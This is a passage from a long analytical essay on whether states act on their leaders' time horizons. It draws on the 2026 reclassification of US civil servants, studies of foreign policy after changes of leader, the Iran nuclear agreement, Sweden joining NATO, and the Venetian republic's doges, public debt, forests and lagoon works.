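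In June 2026 Trump reclassified close to 8,000 federal civil servants as at-will employees (Bogardus 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). Agencies had one week to carry out the order (Wagner 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). Those affected were a small share of the government's some two million civilian employees, but about 97 per cent of them were in the top grade of the general pay scale or in senior leadership posts (Rock-Torcivia 2026, *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science*). These are the people who brief a new administration and are likely to know why an old programme exists. By August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert (Heckman 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*), and other agencies had begun advertising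 jobs in the new category (Wagner 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*).

The government argues that supervisors find it very hard to remove officials for misconduct or poor work, and that some officials deliberately obstruct an elected president. Scott Kupor, the director of the personnel office, wrote that some resist or "slow-walk" the president's policies because they know nothing will happen to them. FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* notes that he gave no evidence for his suggestion that some pursue policies of their own. The rule forbids political discrimination and mass layoffs under the new category, but critics doubt that this will be enough. Max Stier of the non-partisan Partnership for Public Service said that agencies could use the rule to replace experts with the president's supporters,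 and a coalition of more than thirty unions and other groups promised to sue. About 94 per cent of the 40,000 public comments opposed the proposal, though commenters are not a representative sample.

Kupor makes much the same complaint as Glennon, but from the president's side. Job security protects both an engineer who refuses to falsify a flood estimate and one who delays a policy because he dislikes it. A government that removes protection for the second will find it hard to keep it for the first, because the first cannot be sure how his superiors will interpret his refusal. The president changed the terms of employment of thousands of senior officials by order, which counts against Glennon's claim that presidential control is only nominal.

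Earlier research gives some idea of the likely effect on expertise. Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, model officials deciding whether to acquire knowledge that is useful only in government. In their model, officials who care about policy acquire it if they expect to keep their jobs and have some influence over policy. David Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, compared the Bush administration's own ratings of federal programmes and found that those under career managers scored higher than those under political appointees. The appointees were often better educated, but the career managers knew their agencies better and stayed longer. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) found that when a new party narrowly won the mayor's office in a Brazilian town,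 school staff turnover was higher and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Brazilian schools are very different from American agencies, but comparing close elections makes it more likely that the change of party caused the fall.

The repeated reversals may do as much harm as the rule itself to work whose benefits are years away. Between 2020 and 2026 the government created the category, abolished it, strengthened the old protections and then brought the category back. An official deciding whether to spend ten years learning how a river floods has to allow for the next reversal too.

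### Lasting habits and long horizons

If a bureaucracy had a long horizon of its own, its officials would start expensive projects for distant returns and change them if those returns disappeared. Officials acting only from habit can only continue what others started. On Visingsö, parliament invested in oak for the navy, and the foresters continued the work long after the navy had stopped needing the oak.

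Permanent officials can propose a long-term project such as a sea wall and present the alternatives unfavorably, but they can rarely start one on their own because ministers and legislatures, whose careers in government are shorter, control the money. Expert agencies come closest to having a time horizon of their own, since their staff remember why a plan exists and can tell when it has stopped making sense. But these agencies depend on job protections that a government may be able to withdraw.

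Premise 3 therefore describes the start of a project better than its later years. The minister in the example finishes a wall that she would not have started, so the state invests more in the distant future than she would have chosen. But she will still refuse to start another wall on the same terms, however good the ministry's files are.

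## Whether foreign-policy aims survive a change of leader

A new foreign minister inherits alliances, enemies and promises but can often reverse a policy with one announcement, whereas a new minister who stops a half-built sea wall has to pay the contractor. We might therefore expect foreign policy to follow the leader more closely than public works do. Many diplomats have held the opposite view, that a country has lasting interests which any competent leader will end up serving.

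### The doctrine of permanent interests

The best-known version of the idea that foreign-policy aims endure comes from Lord Palmerston, the British Foreign Secretary, in a debate of 1 March 1848 recorded in Hansard as *Treaty of Adrianople*. A member of parliament had accused him of repeatedly failing to stand up to Russia and other powers. Palmerston replied that it was narrow to treat any country as a permanent friend or foe. "We have no eternal allies, and we have no perpetual enemies," he said, but British interests were "eternal and perpetual".

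Palmerston was defending his freedom to change sides. He thought a country could drop an ally and still be pursuing the same interests, so a record of broken alliances would not refute him.

In a January 1907 memorandum to the Foreign Secretary, the Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe tried to explain why Britain's interests should be permanent. Part of the memorandum appears as *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England* (1907). He argued that Britain, as an island with a scattered empire, needed the strongest navy. Such a navy made it the neighbour of every state with a coast, and those states might combine against it unless its power was useful to them. Britain therefore had to support free trade, protect weaker countries, and oppose any state that tried to dominate the rest. Crowe thought this opposition took "almost the form of a law of nature". He also credited Germany with a lasting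 aim. In his account, Frederick the Great set out to make a small Prussia into a big one, his successors went on annexing land until 1871, and united Germany then extended the same ambition overseas.

In *Defending the National Interest* (1978), the political scientist Stephen Krasner defined the national interest in a way researchers could apply, as the objectives that central decision-makers, chiefly the White House and the State Department, consistently pursue. He studied American policy on foreign raw materials, focusing on disputes in which officials and companies wanted different things. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson refused to send troops to protect American business in Mexico. In 1966 officials relaxed economic sanctions on Peru while Exxon wanted strong pressure. In 1971 they weakened the oil companies' bargaining position by accepting separate negotiations for the Persian Gulf.

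From such cases, Krasner concluded that the government cared least about lowering prices through competition, more about securing supplies, and most about general foreign-policy goals. After 1945, whenever it was prepared to use force, it wanted to keep communists out of power.

A government can evidently keep the same priorities for decades and still pursue them badly. Krasner acknowledged that American policies were often incoherent. Private companies and Congress blocked many plans, including a wartime attempt to buy Aramco, the American oil company in Saudi Arabia. He also thought that leaders had fought communism without weighing ends against means, most damagingly in Vietnam.

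### Can "interest" explain anything?

Palmerston's own speech illustrates the main objection to the doctrine, which is that it can justify opposite policies. Britain had signed a commercial treaty with Frankfurt, partly to keep the city out of the Prussian customs union, and later released the city from it. Palmerston defended both decisions. He had also told parliament that he would send a consul to Cracow, but dropped the plan when Austria, Prussia and Russia objected. He explained that a minister must give up an announced intention if carrying it out would harm the country's interests. He could also have cited the country's interests to justify sending the consul.

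Crowe's version is easier to test, because it implies that Britain will oppose whichever state is strongest, but it does not specify when or how. Classics of Strategy describes how he argued from Britain's interest in a balance of power that it should end the "spirit of accommodation" towards Germany. Someone with the same premise could have recommended concessions until Germany overreached, which is roughly what British governments tried in the 1930s. Krasner's ranking has a different problem, because he derived it from the same cases it is meant to explain.

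In a fair test, researchers would state the interest before the decision and specify what would count as abandoning it. They would also separate the leader's influence from that of events, because a war or slump that brings down a government may change policy even without a new leader. They would compare changes of leader with years when the leader stays, since policies drift then too.

### What happens when leaders change

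Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, separated the effects of leaders from those of events by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the country. They found 57 usable deaths between 1945 and 2000 and compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

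If leaders made no difference, growth would vary across these deaths by about as much as it normally does in the same countries. The variation was 31 per cent higher. This result falls just outside the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance on one statistical test and well inside it on another. The variation was 62 per cent higher than normal for the 29 autocrats who died, but no higher than normal for the 22 democratic leaders. The autocrats who mattered most were those without political parties or legislatures to restrain them.

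Jones and Olken tested armed conflict the same way they tested growth and found no unusual change after a leader's death. They caution that wars are rare and their sample may be too small to detect an effect. The result for democracies has a further weakness, because the method detects no effect when the successor resembles the dead leader, and a democratic leader who dies in office is usually replaced by a colleague from the same party. An election that puts the opposition in power could change far more.

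Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll (2015) distinguished new leaders who relied on the same groups of supporters as their predecessors from those who relied on different ones. Harry Truman's succession to Franklin Roosevelt kept the same party in power, for example, while Dwight Eisenhower's victory in 1952 did not. In United Nations General Assembly votes from 1946 to 2008, countries changed their voting more when the new leader had different supporters, though this effect was weaker in democracies. *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly* similarly reports that when an autocrat who depends on a few supporters falls, his country's voting becomes more volatile and tends to move towards a neutral position in relation to the United States.

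Votes at the United Nations commit a state to little, so alliances are a harder test. Leeds, Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) examined alliances between 1919 and 1989 to see when states broke their commitments. In non-democracies, a new leader with different supporters made a violation more likely. They found no such effect in democracies. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the comparison to trade and economic sanctions. That study covers changes of leader from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies*. Leeds and Mattes think elections and the rules for making policy leave democratic leaders with less reason and less opportunity to change course. Career officials who stay on under the new leader probably also help keep policy consistent.

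These findings count against the worry, which Alexis de Tocqueville shared, that frequent elections make democracies unreliable abroad. They bear less directly on premise 3, the claim that a state acts on its leaders' time horizon. An alliance usually costs money now and may bring protection much later, so a government that keeps one it did not choose could be acting patiently. But a newly elected leader needs the support of many of the same voters as their predecessor, and if those voters like the alliance today, the leader can keep it without being patient.

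### Enemies that outlast their leaders

Rivalries between states may survive even more changes of leader. Michael Colaresi, Karen Rasler and William Thompson (2007), in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, count two states as rivals if their leaders see each other as competitors, threats and enemies. They identify rivals from diplomatic histories rather than the number of clashes, to avoid defining a rivalry by the wars it is supposed to explain. They list more than 170 rivalries since 1816. In an earlier version of this work, Thompson calculated that rivals fought on opposite sides in about three-quarters of the wars between states in that period.

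National leaders hold office for a little over four years on average, so a forty-year rivalry involves nine or ten leaders on each side. India and Pakistan have been rivals since 1947, and India has had fourteen prime ministers in that time.

A rivalry can persist across changes of leader without anyone looking far ahead. Colaresi (2004) found that leaders who made concessions to a rival and got nothing back were more likely to lose office. Trying to end a rivalry therefore puts a leader at immediate risk, while most of the benefits of peace come later and go largely to successors. Successive leaders who care only about their own time in office would keep the rivalry going, even if each would have preferred not to inherit it.

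Egypt's peace with Israel took a leader willing to run the risk. Anwar Sadat signed the treaty in 1979, and Islamist soldiers assassinated him in 1981. His successors have kept it, including Mohamed Morsi, whose Muslim Brotherhood had opposed it. Judging by the studies of leader change, Morsi was a likely candidate to break the treaty, since he relied on different supporters than his predecessors and Egypt's democratic institutions were new and weak. But breaking it would have put at risk about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, which the army depended on.

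### Whether a promise belongs to the state or the leader

When a leader breaks an international agreement, other governments can distrust the leader, the country or both. In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith explore what happens if governments punish only the leader, by refusing to cooperate until that person is out of office.

Suppose two states each gain 3 a year from an agreement. A leader who cheats gets 5 that year, but the partner then withdraws and both states get only 1 a year until that leader leaves office. If the leader has a 24 per cent chance of leaving each year and discounts future gains by 1 per cent a year, cheating brings an immediate gain of 2 and an average loss of about 6 over the rest of the term. Cheating benefits the leader only if the yearly chance of leaving is above about 50 per cent. A leader who knows that this year is their last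 in office will cheat, but the partner will cooperate again with the next leader.

This arrangement also gives citizens a reason to remove a leader who cheats, because doing so recovers 2 a year for their country. Where voters can do this easily, a leader who cheats risks losing office as well as the agreement. An autocrat's subjects would have to risk their lives to remove their leader, so the threat is weaker and relations depend more on who holds power. Trade between pairs of states fits this prediction. It stays fairly constant through changes of leader in countries where leaders need broad support, and declines after such changes where they need only a few backers.

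If foreigners blame the state instead, a good reputation resembles the project that pays 0.05 a year forever. It is worth about 3.32 to the state but only 0.15 to a leader with a 24 per cent exit rate who doesn't care what happens afterwards. That leader will break a promise for any immediate gain above 0.15, and successors will bear the rest of the loss. Punishing only the leader prevents this waste, because the damage ends when the leader leaves office. But then nobody can rely on a promise beyond the term of the person who made it, so a president with two years left cannot usefully sign a fifteen-year agreement.

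In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth tested how people assign reputations. They ran two survey experiments, one about unnamed countries and one about a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran, and varied what respondents read about past behaviour. Respondents held a country's record against it even under a new leader, and this effect was large. The leader's personal record had a moderate effect, which grew when the leader had more influence over the decision. So people seem to blame whoever they think made the choice. But survey answers about imaginary crises are only a rough guide to how foreign ministries reason.

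Behaviour towards new leaders suggests that reputation is at least partly personal, since there would be little point in testing a newcomer if only the country's record mattered. Research described by Binghamton University examines a "turnover trap" in which a new leader and a foreign adversary probe each other. Its examples include the public threats that Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un exchanged in 2017.

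### The Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of sanctions. One term was that Iran would not enrich uranium beyond 3.67 per cent for fifteen years. Barack Obama had eighteen months left in office, and he did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which would have required a two-thirds majority.

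The two sides had already argued in public about whether such a promise would bind the next president. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders, warning that under American constitutional practice Obama's successor could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". They pointed out that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of the senators would serve well beyond that. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that a change of administration does not free a country from its obligations, the principle Taft had applied to Costa Rica.

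The senators made the better prediction. Four presidential elections would take place before the fifteen years ran out. If each had an even chance of producing a president who would cancel the agreement, its chance of surviving all four was one in sixteen. Trump won the first and withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 looks like the behaviour that Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found in non-democracies, where leaders with new supporters are more likely to drop a predecessor's commitments. But Britain and France also changed leaders between 2015 and 2018, and both stayed in the agreement. The American commitment had weaker domestic support from the start, since it was not a ratified treaty and the Republican Party openly opposed it. Democracies usually have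 broader support for their commitments, and without it the American one did not survive a change of president.

McGillivray and Smith's theory implies that cooperation could have resumed once Trump left office. Joe Biden wanted to restore the agreement in 2021, but the talks failed. One obstacle was Iran's request for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, which Biden could not give. Iran was treating unreliability as a trait of the American state, not just of Trump. By then Iran was also enriching uranium to 60 per cent and had elected a more hardline president, so it had less reason to accept the old terms whoever was in the White House. In June 2025, with Trump back in office, the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites.

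The agreement also shows how the consequences of breaking a promise can fall on a successor. Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the withdrawal, then exceeded them in stages. It took its largest steps late in Trump's first term and after he left office, so Biden had to deal with most of the effects.

### Sweden gives up non-alignment

Sweden fought its last war in 1814 and then stayed out of military alliances for about two centuries. King Charles XIV John declared the country neutral in 1834, and the policy lasted under his successors and more than thirty prime ministers. Governments compromised it under pressure, letting German troops cross Swedish territory during the Second World War and secretly preparing to receive Western help during the Cold War.

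In November 2021 Sweden's defence minister, Peter Hultqvist, assured a congress of his Social Democratic party that he would never take part in a process of joining NATO. Magdalena Andersson, from the same party, became prime minister at the end of that month and kept him in his post. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Andersson's government applied for NATO membership in May, and Sweden joined in March 2024.

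So a policy that had survived every change of governing party ended while the same party was in power. A study that looked only for new leaders with different supporters would have missed the largest shift in Swedish foreign policy since the Napoleonic Wars. Palmerston could have answered that Sweden's interest in security had stayed the same and only the means had changed. That may be true, but it would have been equally true if Sweden had stayed out of NATO.

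The policy's age is also poor evidence that Sweden was patient. Non-alignment promised each government a benefit during its own term, because it lowered the risk of being drawn into a war between great powers. The armed forces Sweden kept during the Cold War, which were unusually large for its size, also offered protection at the time. When the near-term calculation changed, Sweden gave up the two-hundred-year-old policy in less than three months.

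### American alliances in 2025 and 2026

Trump, who had called NATO obsolete in 2017, returned to office as president of its strongest member less than a year after Sweden joined. In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) had argued that American policy was steadier from Obama to Trump to Biden than the contrast between the three men suggested. But *Stability or Change?* cites earlier research which found that American alignment with Western states fell under the first Trump administration.

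Trump's second term has tested the claim much harder. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine for about a week. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs against eight European members of NATO to pressure them into accepting American control of Greenland, and withdrew the threat within days.

The National Security Strategy of December 2025 set out a wider change. According to a commentary in Responsible Statecraft, it seeks "strategic stability" with Russia, treats China as merely a competitor and warns that Europe faces "civilizational erasure". The commentary says the strategy opens up choices that American policy had excluded for at least forty years. An essay in American Affairs sees the strategy as a mixture of radical right-wing ideology and an older belief in American supremacy, which Pentagon planners and opponents of China share. It disagrees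 that the strategy marks a retreat into spheres of influence. The essay argues that these groups define American interests differently and that the president's definition will prevail.

If so, Krasner's method is harder to apply here than to his own cases, where he could look for aims that the White House and the State Department shared across many administrations. Aims that belong to one president will count as a national interest only if later presidents keep them, which nobody can know yet. But American governments have complained since the 1950s that Europeans spend too little on defence, so that part of the new policy already has a long history. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, so Trump got more of what his predecessors had wanted than they did.

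Congress has tried to make the alliance harder to abandon. A law of December 2023 forbids the president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The defence act of December 2025 restricts cuts that would take American forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days. The Iran agreement lacked commitment devices of this kind. Their effect is limited, though, because allies also need to believe that the president will fight, and no law can guarantee that they will.

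The leader-change studies describe averages over a century, so one country's sharp turn does not refute them. But the turn suggests that democratic constraints on foreign policy are weaker where the president can act alone, as with aid deliveries, tariffs and threats, than where the law requires Congress to agree.

European governments now have to decide whether the United States is an unreliable ally only under Trump or will remain one after he leaves office in January 2029. Germany amended its constitution in March 2025 to let it borrow more for defence, and two months later the European Union approved 150 billion euros in loans for joint arms purchases. Russia gives European governments reason to rearm under any American president, so the spending does not prove that they have stopped trusting the United States. But many of the weapons will arrive after Trump has left office, and governments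 that expected his successor to restore the old security guarantee would have had less reason to pay for them.

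## Venice's short-serving doges and long-lived republic

American allies now have to plan around the date the president leaves office, but governments that dealt with the Republic of Venice had less reason to watch the health of its head of state, the doge. Venice, a trading city at the northern end of the Adriatic, governed itself for about a thousand years, until 1797. About eighty doges reigned between 1172, when the city acquired a parliament, and the end of the republic, so the average reign lasted less than eight years.

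A doge who cared only about his own reign would have refused to build the project that costs 1 and pays 0.05 a year, because it would have been worth only about 0.31 to him. Yet Venice maintained a public debt, oak forests and the channels of its lagoon for centuries. Venice is therefore an obvious candidate for a counterexample to premise 3, the claim that a state acts on its leaders' time horizon.

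### How the merchants tied the doge's hands

Early doges behaved much like kings. Between 810 and 1032 every doge was a relative of another doge, and most came from three dynasties, as Puga and Trefler (2014) show in *International Trade and Institutional Change*. Merchants who had grown rich on trade with Constantinople then began to restrict the doges' power. From 1032 a doge could no longer appoint his successor and had to consult judges. In 1172 a mob killed Doge Vitale Michiel II after his expedition against the Byzantine Empire failed, and the leading merchant families set up an elected parliament, the Great Council. The council gradually took over choosing the doge, and its six ducal councillors had to agree to his important decisions.

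Each new doge swore a public oath that listed what he could not do, such as seizing state property or judging cases against himself. The Great Council added to the list at every election. From 1501, inquisitors also examined each doge's conduct after his death and could fine his heirs. The risk of a fine on his estate could still deter a doge in his last year, whereas no threat works on a senior member who is about to leave the three-member council described earlier.

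Most policy came from the Senate, some two hundred nobles who debated war, diplomacy, trade and finance. The Council of Ten dealt with threats to the state. The nobles created it in July 1310, a few weeks after an armed revolt, to track down the rebels' supporters, and they never dissolved it. In 1355 Doge Marin Falier tried to overthrow the nobles' government, and the Ten had him beheaded.

### Choosing a doge by lot and vote

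From 1268 the Great Council elected the doge by alternating lotteries and votes. A lottery picked thirty members, and a second lottery reduced them to nine. The nine chose forty people, reduced by lot to twelve. The twelve chose twenty-five, reduced by lot to nine. Those nine chose forty-five, reduced by lot to eleven. The eleven chose forty-one electors, who elected the doge with at least twenty-five votes.

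The votes between the drawings of lots required large majorities. Each of the first forty, for example, needed the support of seven of the nine electors. A faction with 60 per cent of the Great Council could have won any simple majority vote there, but it would have held at least seven of the nine seats only about 23 per cent of the time. Otherwise its opponents would have held at least three seats and could have blocked its candidates, so the two sides would have had to bargain.

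Bargaining of this kind favours a candidate whom nobody fears, and an old man is easier to accept because he will not reign for long. *The Venetian Republic as a Gerontocracy* (Finlay 1978) collects evidence on the ages of Venetian rulers. Doges elected between 1400 and 1600 took office at an average age of 72, according to *Politics in Renaissance Venice*, a review of Finlay's later book in the London Review of Books. Popes elected in those centuries were on average more than ten years younger. In 1618 one candidate for doge, who at 63 was too young, walked with a stoop in the weeks before the election to look older.

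### Old men in short posts

The other officeholders were also old by the standards of the time. Nobles normally entered the Great Council at 25, but Finlay found that the most powerful posts usually went to men in their fifties, sixties or older. Members of the Council of Ten served for only a year, and the six chief ministers who prepared the Senate's business for only six months. The rules usually barred a man from returning to the same post at once, so he moved to another. A minister might go to the Ten, then to an embassy, and then back to the ministry.

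By the time a man became doge, he had probably spent more than forty years in this circuit and helped make the policies he inherited. The men who would replace him had served with him for much of that time. A new doge therefore brought less change than a new president who brings his own party and advisers.

The same people also kept power when the offices changed. During the War of the League of Cambrai (1509–17), when much of Europe attacked Venice, the government needed money so badly that it in effect sold Senate seats to rich young men. The leading nobles responded by doing more of their business in the Council of Ten, which had 71 members by 1523 despite its name.

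The nobles may have chosen old doges to avoid reigns like that of Francesco Foscari, the longest-serving doge. He was about fifty when he was elected in 1423. His predecessor, Tommaso Mocenigo, had reportedly warned on his deathbed that Foscari would bring war. Venice then fought Milan on the Italian mainland for most of the next thirty years, and in 1457 the Ten forced Foscari, by then in his eighties, to resign. The Senate had also voted for the wars, so he was not solely responsible, but he could promote the same policy for a generation. Doges were usually elected in their seventies and were unlikely to serve that long.

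Finlay's sources also show that the republic's politics were undignified. Marin Sanudo, a nobleman whose diary covers 1496 to 1533, describes nobles selling their votes and chanting their candidates' names in the Great Council. One group of poor nobles sold their votes so openly that people called them the "Switzers", after the Swiss mercenaries. Even so, the losers did not take up arms, and according to the London Review of Books, the nobles were willing to compromise and keep to the rules.

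### The families that stayed

The same families could expect to remain in politics because the Great Council had closed to newcomers. Puga and Trefler compiled the names of its members from 1261 to 1296, before the closure, and found that 47 of the 162 families with seats at the start had none by the end. Fifty new families had entered, mostly with money made in trade, and old families such as the Falier were losing ground to them.

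In February 1297 the Great Council voted that anyone who had sat in it during the previous four years could return with the approval of twelve members of a smaller body, the Council of Forty. It was much harder for outsiders to get in. The Great Council abolished the election of new members in 1319, and from 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had sat in it could sit. Historians call these changes the *Serrata*, or closure. But the council also let in many families who might otherwise have caused trouble. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none just before the closure, and membership had more than doubled to about 950.

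The closure made families much less likely to lose their place in the Great Council. Before it, about 1.2 per cent of families dropped out each year, compared with about 0.14 per cent between 1323 and 1500. The earlier rate is somewhat too high, because 31 of the families that had lost all their seats came back during the closure. If we count only the payments a family would receive while it kept its seat, the project would have been worth about 2.2 to it before the closure and 4.4 afterwards. A noble in 1400 could expect his descendants to govern Venice for longer than most states have existed.

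The calculation treats a family as though it were a person, and only a noble who cared about his descendants would reason this way, as many probably did. Nobles' sons inherited their seats, their family names and often their business, so a Venetian noble had something like a king's stake in the next reign. Unlike a king, he shared power with hundreds of colleagues who had a similar interest in their children's future.

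### A public debt that lasted

Venice financed its wars with compulsory loans from its richer citizens, in proportion to their wealth. Global Financial Data's *Birds, Boats and Bonds in Venice* describes how the government combined the outstanding loans in 1262 into a permanent fund, which paid nominal interest of 5 per cent a year and had no set date for repaying the capital. Lenders who needed their money back could sell their claims, so the city had a market in government bonds more than four centuries before England had a national debt.

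Reinhold Mueller's history of Venetian finance, *The Venetian Money Market* (1997), describes more than a century of regular interest payments after 1262. This continuity impressed investors at home and abroad, and in good years bonds could sell for more than face value. Sixteen doges held office in that period, and none repudiated his predecessors' debts.

Venice stopped paying interest on its debt during the War of Chioggia (1378–81), when Genoa, its main trading rival, captured a town at the edge of the lagoon. The government also imposed huge new loans and ended the bonds' exemption from the taxes levied for further loans. The debt grew to between six and nine times its size in 1344, and the price of a bond fell as low as 19 per cent of face value, according to notes quoted in Jovanovich (2013), *Venetian Prestiti Interest Rates From 1285 to 1502*. At that price, a buyer would have earned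 26 per cent a year if Venice had gone on paying 5 per cent. The price fell partly because citizens had to sell old bonds to pay for new ones.

Payments resumed after the war at a lower rate. The mainland wars of the fifteenth century then left the fund years behind on its payments, and in 1482 the government opened a new one with better terms for new lenders. It kept demanding forced loans while failing to pay interest regularly (Pezzolo 2018). The number of citizens who could not pay rose sharply, and the government went back to short-term borrowing to meet urgent needs. *Foreign Investment in Venetian Government Bonds* explains that by the early fourteenth century the office that bought the city's grain was already taking deposits and lending most of the money to the state.

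Venice's creditors could therefore rely on being paid in peacetime and in small wars, but not in a war that endangered the city. The government usually tried to make up for its failures to pay. In the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries it paid off most of its old debt, which few governments have ever done.

### Why cities borrowed more cheaply than kings

Medieval monarchs seldom managed to borrow long term. Stasavage (2015), in *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, compares the interest rates of 31 European states between 1250 and 1750. He finds that self-governing cities began long-term borrowing in the thirteenth century, while larger states followed only around 1500. The average city also paid about two percentage points less in interest, and kept this advantage until well into the eighteenth century.

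| Borrower | Date | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edward III of England, short-term loans | 1328–32 | 26% |
| Crown of Castile | early 1500s | nearly 10% |
| Crown of France | 1522 | 8.3% |
| Crown of Castile | 1598 | over 6% |
| Genoa | 1598 | 3% |
| Dutch Republic | early 1600s | 3% |

The figures are mostly the rates at which governments issued debt, because records of market prices rarely survive. This is a weakness for Italian cities such as Venice, which forced their citizens to lend whatever the rate. The nominal rate on Venetian bonds stayed at 5 per cent while their price fell from above 100 to well below it.

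Stasavage's explanation is that the cities' lenders also governed them. Merchants bought most of the debt and held most of the seats on city councils, which met often and controlled both taxes and spending. Taxes on goods, which fell heavily on poorer people without seats, paid much of the interest. Comparing the same cities at different times, he finds that interest rates were about 4.7 points lower when merchants held more than half the council seats. The comparison uses only 73 observations, and an economic crisis could have both driven the merchants from power and alarmed lenders. But controlling for each city's population, which would have fallen in a severe crisis, barely changes the result.

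A parliament alone did not ensure that a state repaid its debts. In 1576 the French king asked the Estates General, the national assembly, for new taxes to pay his bondholders. Most bondholders lived in Paris, and the assembly's provincial majority refused the taxes. The assembly's power to limit the king thus caused a default, because few of its members were creditors.

Lenders' wealth does not seem to explain the difference either. Large kingdoms also contained rich cities, and in the Books and Ideas interview *Small States Big Credit*, Stasavage points out that city-states still borrowed cheaply when their economies stagnated. Chilosi (2014) is more sceptical in *Risky institutions*. In his data on Italian public debt between the Renaissance and the eighteenth century, parliaments made little difference to borrowing costs, and rule by creditors may have raised them, because republican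 oligarchs could pay themselves a markup.

If Stasavage is right, Venice's reliability as a debtor is weaker evidence of patience than it appears. A noble who voted to pay the interest also received some of it, usually within the year. He did not need to think about the next war, although good credit would help the city fight it. Like the kings who introduced primogeniture, the nobles supported an institution with distant benefits because it served their immediate interests.

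### Oak, silt and sea walls

Forests are a better test of a state's time horizon, because an oak takes about a century to grow large enough for shipbuilding. Karl Appuhn's *A Forest on the Sea* (2009) describes how Venice tried to secure timber for the Arsenal, its state shipyard. In 1471 the government reserved the oak forest of the Montello for the navy. In the following century it sent officials to survey its mainland forests and record the trees that the Arsenal might use. These officials served short terms, like most Venetian officials, but their successors could use the surveys to check which trees had disappeared.

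Venice had to defend its forests constantly against villagers who wanted firewood, pasture and building timber, whereas the Swedish oaks on Visingsö survived because nobody had to decide again to keep them. The Arsenal needed oak until the end of the republic, so the policy didn't outlive its purpose. The people who made the policy also bore little of its burden, much of which fell on mainland villagers who lost the use of their woods and had no vote in Venice.

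The lagoon needed even more care, because silt from rivers would eventually have turned much of it into marsh, ruining the harbour and leaving the city open to attack by land. Venice began diverting the Brenta, the most troublesome river, in the fourteenth century, and set up a permanent water board in 1501. Between 1600 and 1604 it cut a new channel for the Po, whose delta was growing towards the lagoon's southern entrances. From 1744 to 1782 it built stone walls along the barrier islands to keep out the Adriatic, and they still stand.

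This work often conflicted with the nobles' interests, because many of them had bought land on the mainland. In the mid-sixteenth century the landowner Alvise Cornaro proposed draining parts of the lagoon's edge for farming. Cristoforo Sabbadino, the water board's engineer, argued that the lagoon would silt up if it lost its tidal margins, and the government broadly followed his advice. The lagoon also protected the nobles' houses and trade in their own lifetimes, so they had reason to preserve it even if they didn't care about the eighteenth century. Even so, the government diverted the Po in response to a danger that was still decades away, and premise 3 would not lead us to expect that from a government of old men with one-year posts.

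### Who gained from the closure

The families that protected the lagoon also used their secure position to keep competitors out of its trade. Before the closure, many Venetians entered long-distance trade through a contract called the *colleganza*. An investor supplied the capital, and a travelling merchant took the goods abroad and usually kept a quarter of the profit, so a man with no money could become rich. Puga and Trefler examined 381 of these contracts. Families outside the Great Council took part in 51 per cent of those from 1241 to 1261, and in 27 per cent of those from 1310 to 1323. A 1324 law forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth, and commoners appear in only one of the 34 surviving contracts from then until 1342.

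The state also took over the galley convoys that carried spices, silk and cash, the most profitable goods. It owned the ships and auctioned each voyage, but only nobles could bid. Over the next two centuries a few families came to dominate the bidding, often by intermarrying, and between 1495 and 1529 twelve of them held about half the shares. In 1506 one investor told his son, a galley commander, to collude with the other captains to force down the price of wool in Valencia and raise it in Venice.

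The state had the right to use the galleys in war, but after 1500 the families who controlled them increasingly evaded its demands when these conflicted with business. Some of the most powerful nobles were thus withholding ships from the navy while forest officials were reserving oak for warships the navy would need in a hundred years.

Many nobles, however, gained little from the closure, because a seat in the Great Council did not guarantee an income. After the plague of 1348 and the wars with Genoa, many were poor. They used their votes to reserve paid government jobs for themselves, which gave them a reason not to rebel. This helped keep the republic stable, but officials were chosen more for birth than for ability.

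Other self-governing cities may have followed a similar path. Stasavage (2014), in *Was Weber Right?*, used population as a rough measure of economic growth in 173 western European cities between 1000 and 1800. Self-governing cities at first grew faster than those under princes, but after about 108 years of self-government they grew more slowly. He suggests that the merchants and craftsmen who ran them protected their own property well but shut newcomers out of trades, which did more harm over time as new techniques appeared. A prince who taxed everybody had more reason to keep trades open. In Lombardy, for example, the Visconti rulers stopped towns from imposing such restrictions in the fourteenth century.

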